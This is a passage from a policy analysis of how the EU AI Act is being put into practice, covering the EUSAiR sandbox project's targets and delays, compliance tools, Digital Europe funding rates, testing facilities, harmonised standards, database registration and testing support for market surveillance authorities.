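The other example shows how much depends on the initial legal classification. An authority guides a company that uses emotion recognition in recruitment through the sandbox, treating the system as high-risk. Yet the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban arguably covers job applicants. If it does, no amount of testing could make the system legal.

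Real cases raise similar problems. *Evaluating an AI Act Regulatory Sandbox Framework Against Pilot Cases* (van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues, June 2026) reports preliminary findings from 46 pilot cases and five workshops in the Nordic countries. A system's purpose was hard to define at entry, some cases were borderline high-risk, and new capabilities could change a system's purpose while it was in the sandbox. Authorities also had trouble tracking products once they were on the market. The Configurator tracks versions, which can help with changing systems, but it cannot settle borderline legal cases.

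In September 2025 the Configurator was still a design, although two research centres in Luxembourg had begun to build it.

### Delivery against the targets

EUSAiR's pilots have taken longer than planned. The Commission's page scheduled them for October 2025 to April 2026. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), gives June 2026 as the end date and says there is room for up to 90 use cases. Vouched, an identity verification company that won a place, describes pilots running from April to September 2026, with real-world testing added as a third option.

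The project presented guides and templates at a webinar in January 2026, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes Webinar* (2026). It also supported a workshop organised by the CybeRights Center. The workshop led to a policy note in September 2026 with recommendations for national authorities.

| Target | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Result |
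|---|---|---|
| Common guidelines, ideally by the end of September 2025 | Preliminary assessment in 2025; guides and templates presented in January 2026 | Partly delivered; completion date unconfirmed |
| Tests with developers, ideally by the end of March 2026 | Pilots scheduled from October 2025, later extended to September 2026 | Overran by about six months |
| All 27 member states organise or join a sandbox | One operating sandbox confirmed, in Spain | Far from met |
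| At least 60 developers in the testing phase | Room for up to 90 use cases | Number of participants unconfirmed |
| At least 40% of them start-ups or small firms | EUSAiR aims for half | Actual share unconfirmed |
| 40 authorities and other stakeholders consulted | Workshops and consultations | Number unconfirmed |
| Final analysis and recommendations by the end of the project | Policy note from one workshop | Final analysis unconfirmed |

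The study by van de Hoef and colleagues covers 46 cases, but its abstract does not identify the pilots they came from. If these were all of EUSAiR's cases, the total would be well below the target of 60.

EUSAiR has little influence over the 27-country target, because only governments can open sandboxes. In August 2025, Spain's was the only one in operation, according to figures from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin reports. It had opened that year with 12 high-risk systems. Five other countries were setting up sandboxes, four had announced plans and 16 had not, which leaves one country unaccounted for.

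Spain's sandbox is still the only confirmed one in late 2026. In July, *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the foresight company Shaping Tomorrow, included among the developments to watch for the opening of sandboxes in other countries and the AI Office's public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which the Act requires. Without that list, a sandbox could open with little notice outside its own country, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

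### Late rules and an early end

EUSAiR's guidelines had to follow the Commission's implementing act, but the Commission did not publish even a draft of the act until December 2025, more than two months after the guidelines were due. The European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* invited comments on the draft until 13 January 2026, and the EU's data protection supervisor commented on it in March (EDPS, 2026). Shaping Tomorrow listed the act's adoption as a future event in July.

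National authorities could not wait for all this, because until late July 2026 the law required them to open their sandboxes that August. AESIA published its own guidelines in December 2025, based on its first cases. In May 2025, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur started a simulated sandbox with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. They worked through two medical AI cases and published a final report in March 2026. This national work is useful to other countries, but authorities may have to change any scheme they design before the common rules arrive.

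The European Commission's draft act would apply the same rules to every sandbox so that authorities interpret the law in the same way and recognise each other's results. The postponement to August 2027 also gives states time to adjust, but the extra year will help little unless the rules are published well before then.

Mutual recognition also makes differences between authorities more important, because if every country accepts a sandbox's results, one lenient or understaffed authority can affect the whole EU market. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. Technical testing would widen the resource gap, since an authority can give legal guidance with its own staff but may have to hire outside experts to test a system. EUSAiR's response, according to its *Project Overview*, is a training kit for people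 who will teach other officials, along with small formal qualifications. This spreads knowledge at low cost, but officials still need time and a budget to apply it.

The 2024 call tied EUSAiR to the AI innovation accelerator's tools and platform, so a delay to the accelerator would leave EUSAiR with less to test and nowhere permanent to host its guidelines. EUSAiR plans to build its own online platform with a collection of good practices, which partly reduces this risk, but somebody will have to maintain that platform after the grant ends.

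The grant's end date is now the most obvious problem. Under the original timetable, EUSAiR would have had four months with sandboxes open across the EU, enough to correct some mistakes in its guidelines and collect early lessons. Unless the Commission has extended the project, it ended on 30 November 2026, eight months before the new deadline for opening sandboxes. Its analysis would then rest mainly on its own pilots and Spain's experience. Article 57 allows but does not require the Commission to keep giving authorities technical support, though the Commission must still build an online interface for the sandboxes. If a sandbox opens on the new deadline, its first annual report is due in August 2028, 20 months after the grant's scheduled end.

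## Compliance tools, testing capacity and standards

The start-up whose software ranks job applicants must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from December 2027, even if it never enters a sandbox. It must classify its system, build it to the requirements, test it, carry out a conformity assessment and register it in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can then check the product. Digital Europe supports most of these steps, but in very different amounts. It provides EUR 110 million for sites where developers test products, and EUR 1.5 million to prepare laboratories that would test products for the authorities.

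### Classifying the system

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. A system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk label if it does only a narrow task, such as sorting files, and poses no significant risk. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics, so the ranking software is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* describes the Compliance Checker, a digital tool that helps companies find out whether the Act applies to them. The tool is part of the Single Information Platform, which also holds guidance and material from member states. The Service Desk answers individual questions. Both the platform and the Service Desk were running by November 2025, when the Commission cited them in its Omnibus proposal and promised more digital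 tools.

Small firms can also use a questionnaire from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, EIT Digital and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in standardisation. According to the Alliance's *AI Act Conformity Tool* page, the questionnaire sorts AI systems into four risk levels and gives each user a report with advice. It is unclear who paid for it.

In May 2025 the Commission added the establishment and operation of the Service Desk to Digital Europe's 2023–2024 work programme. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2023) 1862* (2025) lists this last, in a single line with no amount. The same annex budgets EUR 15.25 million for ENISA's cybersecurity work, including standards, guidance and a reporting platform for the Cyber Resilience Act. The Single Information Platform shares a website with the Service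 Desk, so the same money probably funds both.

### The AI Innovation Accelerator

Once the start-up knows that its software is high-risk, it has to manage risks throughout the product's life, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The software must also be accurate, robust and secure. The accelerator, the largest topic in the 2024 call, was supposed to help with all of this.

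The winner would build software that small firms could use to assess their own conformity, manage risks and monitor their products after sale. It would also develop benchmarks for data quality, accuracy, robustness and safety, run training courses, and give small firms and public authorities personal technical and legal support. The single online platform had priority. EuroAccess' funding guide entry *EU AI Innovation Accelerator preparatory action* lists a project length of 12 to 24 months.

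The Commission asked for more in the call document than in an earlier, shorter topic text, though the budget is EUR 6 million in both. The earlier text, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *EU AI Innovation Accelerator preparatory action*, requires only prototypes of the classification and self-assessment tools and describes the platform as a place to publish the project's own results. In the call document, EU Grants asks for the release of a classification tool and for a "one-stop shop" for any company or authority with questions about the Act.

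It is unclear whether anyone won the grant. Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU funding, lists the topic as closed and names no recipient. Two documents suggest that the project exists. The Commission's interim evaluation lists the accelerator as part of the programme's support for the Act, and under the current work programme, pilot projects on generative AI in public administration are to cooperate with it. But the Commission may only have been describing its plans. A project that started on schedule in early 2025 would be nearly finished by December 2026 and should have tools to show, but none has come to light.

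In the meantime, other tools cover part of the accelerator's list.

| What the accelerator was to supply | Closest equivalent by late 2026 | Who paid for the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-classification tool | Compliance Checker; questionnaire for small firms | Probably Digital Europe for the first; unclear for the second |
| Single online platform | Single Information Platform | Probably Digital Europe |
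| Personal support | AI Act Service Desk | Digital Europe, amount unknown |
| Training and explanatory material | Webinars, guidelines and answers to common questions on the platform | Probably Digital Europe |
| Self-assessment software | None confirmed | – |
| Benchmarks for data quality, accuracy, robustness and safety | None confirmed; the Sandbox Configurator, still a design in 2025, would help experts choose tests | Two other Digital Europe projects |

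The start-up can therefore get an explanation of the law, but it may have to buy or build its own compliance software. EUSAiR, which was relying on the accelerator, could publish its guidelines on the Commission's platform but has no obvious substitute for the missing tools.

### Does a 50% rate suit free tools?

If a university had joined the accelerator and spent EUR 600,000 on eligible costs, mainly bought-in software and legal advice, Digital Europe would have paid half and the university would have had to cover the other EUR 300,000. At the 100% rate for the call's sandbox and testing topics, Digital Europe would have paid the full amount.

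Co-funding at 50% lets the EU support twice as much work as full funding would, and partners who spend their own money have a reason not to build tools that nobody wants. A consultancy might accept the loss on the unfunded half of its costs in the hope of meeting future clients. The small firms that use the tools would bear none of this cost, because the tools would be free to them.

But the co-funding rate narrows the choice of who builds the tools. The universities, public bodies and smaller firms that struggle with co-funding are also the ones that best understand what under-resourced users need. The rate also discourages generous support, because every additional EUR 1,000 of personal advice would cost the university EUR 500 and bring in nothing. The project also could not pay small firms for the time they spent trying out its tools, because the call ruled out financial support to third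 parties.

Digital Europe funds some similar services at a higher rate. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026) gives 100% funding to the centre that supports Europe's shared data spaces and to a hub that advises cross-border digital infrastructure consortia. The 50% rate also applies to another set of compliance tools, for automated reporting under EU laws such as environmental rules, with EUR 16.5 million over two calls, but the companies and authorities that take part can expect to save on their own paperwork.

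The accelerator was much closer to a support centre, so a 100% funding rate would have suited it better, even though the same EUR 6 million would then have paid for half as much work. The Commission avoids this problem with the Service Desk by paying for it directly.

### Testing before launch

Developers can already test products at four testing and experimentation facilities, which cover health, agriculture and food, manufacturing, and smart cities. The Commission, the member states and 128 partners launched them in June 2023 with EUR 220 million, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry* (2023). Digital Europe pays half of that over five years. Each facility has between EUR 40 million and EUR 60 million, according to the Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* page. AI-MATTERS, for example, lets robotics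 companies test in realistic production conditions, while CitCom.ai offers test sites for energy, mobility and urban services.

None of the four existing testing facilities specialises in employment, so the recruitment start-up has no obvious place to go, unlike a company with diagnostic software. The Commission plans to fill such gaps with the Apply AI facility, a cross-sectoral testing service with EUR 16 million from Digital Europe. The Commission explicitly intends the facility to serve sandboxes. Under Article 58 of the Act, an authority can direct sandbox participants to a testing facility, and the new one would take those whose products do not fit the existing four.

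The 50% rate is less of a burden here because member states can cover some or all of the other half, within EU state aid limits. EUR 16 million from Digital Europe could therefore support EUR 32 million of work at no cost to the organisations that run the sites. Applicants must show in their proposals where the national money will come from, which favours countries whose governments have already set some aside.

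The facility will be open only to developers with headquarters in the EU or an associated country. It also needs a business model for when public funding ends, which may well mean higher fees for small firms. The Commission expects systems tested there to comply with the AI Act where the Act applies. A good test result does not prove compliance, but a start-up can use it as evidence in its conformity assessment.

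Timing is a problem for both the old and the new sites. If the five years of funding for the four original facilities began in 2023, it will run out around 2028, soon after the first high-risk requirements take effect. The Apply AI facility is in the fourth set of calls under the current plan. Signature usually takes nine months and the grant would last two to three years, so the facility should be running when the requirements begin, but it may not be ready in time to help companies prepare.

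### Standards and conformity assessment

A test is useful only if the start-up knows what result it needs. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but doesn't say how to measure accuracy when a system ranks job applicants, or how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such requirements into procedures engineers can follow.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, in decision C(2023) 3215, to write standards for the AI Act. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose members are experts sent by national standards bodies. The committee writes a draft, and the national bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks whether the finished standard fits the law. A company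 that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

The request set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The experts had to begin before the Act was final and agree on methods in areas where researchers still disagree. In addition, many existing AI standards address risks to the organisation using a system, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure that let them skip the final vote on a draft that already had enough support. The standards were still not ready when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

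The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have linked the start of those rules to the availability of standards and other support. The Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan around a known deadline, but they will have to comply in December 2027 even if important standards are still missing.

Digital Europe pays for only a small part of this work:

- **Industry and national bodies** carry most of the cost. Companies, universities and public bodies pay the experts they send, while national standards bodies live largely on membership fees and sales of standards.
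- **Other EU programmes** also contribute. The Single Market Programme supports CEN and CENELEC and helps pay for small firms, consumers and trade unions to be represented. Horizon Europe has funded StandICT.eu, a project that gives grants to individual experts.
- **Digital Europe** pays for contributions from its projects. The testing pilot was supposed to help JTC 21 develop standards for checking high-risk systems. The accelerator was to cooperate with the standards bodies and build its tools on their work.

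Neither of these Digital Europe projects has a separate amount for standards. The testing pilot had EUR 1.5 million for standards work and five other tasks, so it could probably pay for a few experts on the committee at most. A larger budget might not have helped much, because the experts' main difficulty was reaching agreement. But the delay weakened Digital Europe's own projects. The Commission wanted both the accelerator and the testing pilot to build on the emerging standards, so their teams would have had to write tools and test methods while the criteria were still changing.

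The recruitment start-up carries out the conformity assessment internally. It checks its quality management system, its documentation and the design of its software against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. It can do this without a harmonised standard, but must then justify its own methods if an authority questions them.

A company that sells biometric identification faces a greater cost. It must pay a notified body to assess its product unless it applies harmonised standards or common specifications (substitute rules from the Commission), in which case it can use the internal procedure. The accelerator's self-assessment software would have helped the start-up at this stage, but none of the topics in the 2024 call would have covered a notified body's fees.

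### Registration

Before it sells the software, the start-up has to register itself and its product in the EU database of high-risk systems. The entry includes the system's purpose, where in the EU it is on sale, whether it is still on the market and a copy of the declaration of conformity. Public authorities that use Annex III systems also register their use. Most of the database is public, so a rejected job applicant or a journalist could look up a product. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure are registered nationally.

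The Commission has to set up and maintain the database with support from Digital Europe, but it is unclear how much this costs and whether the database is ready. In practice it has to work by December 2027, when the first group of providers will need it. A delay would hurt the public and the authorities more than the start-up, because they would have no other EU-wide overview of these products.

### Testing for the authorities

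Suppose a rejected job applicant complains that hiring software favours men. The market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation, but it may also want to test the software, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. Testing requires specialists, a secure copy of the system and a method that a court would accept. A small country is unlikely to have all of these for every kind of high-risk AI.

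The Act provides for Union AI testing support structures to reinforce member states' capacities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 152* page. The structures test products for authorities, develop new methods of analysis and give independent scientific advice. Article 84 (Article 68a in the draft) sets no deadline for designating the first structure, according to *Union AI Testing Support Structures*, an online copy of the article.

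The facilities that test products for authorities should be separate from those that serve developers. A facility that had helped a company improve its product, and perhaps charged for it, would have an interest in the result if an authority later asked it to test the same product. The two kinds of facility could still share methods.

Digital Europe's pilot was meant to prepare these structures. It would develop a method for testing AI systems against the Act's requirements, identify the equipment and expertise needed, then try the method on real systems. It would also train inspectors, organise workshops for national authorities and advise them on request. The Commission expected the pilot to end with a validated set of test procedures and recommendations for permanent structures.

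The pilot was probably awarded. DevelopmentAid's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024), an entry in a commercial database of grants and tenders, lists it as "Awarded" in a May 2025 update. The recipient, the test procedures, the results and any later designation of a permanent structure under Article 84 are unconfirmed.

The pilot is small, even if it has gone well. Digital Europe is spending about 73 times as much on the four facilities for developers. Some imbalance is reasonable, since testing in hospitals and on factory floors costs more than developing a set of test methods, and developers test far more systems than authorities will inspect. But the pilot's budget is less than EUR 56,000 per member state, which could pay for methods and courses, while a permanent laboratory would need separate funding.

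Such money might come from elsewhere. The Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI includes a call to set up EU-level evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirements in action plan on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2026). The plan focuses on security, and it is uncertain whether its specialists would also test recruitment software for a national authority. The AI Office's safety contracts would not cover this testing, because they are for general-purpose models. Until the Commission designates a structure, an authority that receives the applicant's complaint will have to test the software with its own staff, borrow experts from another country or hire a private laboratory that doesn't also work for the company.
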